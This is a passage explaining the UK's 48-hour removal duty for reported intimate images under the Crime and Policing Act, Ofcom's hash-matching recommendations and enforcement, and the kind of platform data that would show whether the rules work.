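Britain's Crime and Policing Act sets a similar deadline. Social networks and search services must deal with an intimate image within 48 hours of a report, and the Act makes it a crime to disobey an Ofcom decision enforcing this. Ministers can also set up a register of known images for platforms to block, and appoint trusted organisations to report images to platforms. With a register, a victim might not have to report the same picture to one site after another. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) adds that companies must stop people from uploading the image again.

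Ofcom (2026) said in September that it would consult by the end of the year on changes to its codes for the 48-hour rule. It had already added hash matching to its recommendations in May, in *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026). Platforms had until 30 September to introduce hash matching or show that they had something equally effective, and Ofcom opened an enforcement programme to monitor them.

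Ofcom plans to publish a report on the industry's progress in summer 2027. The charity SWGfL says demand for its Revenge Porn Helpline is already growing sharply. That demand will be a poor measure of how well the new rules work, because publicity about the right to removal will probably increase it too. Platforms could give Ofcom better evidence by disclosing how long each reported image stayed online, how many people saw it in that time and how often someone tried to upload it again.
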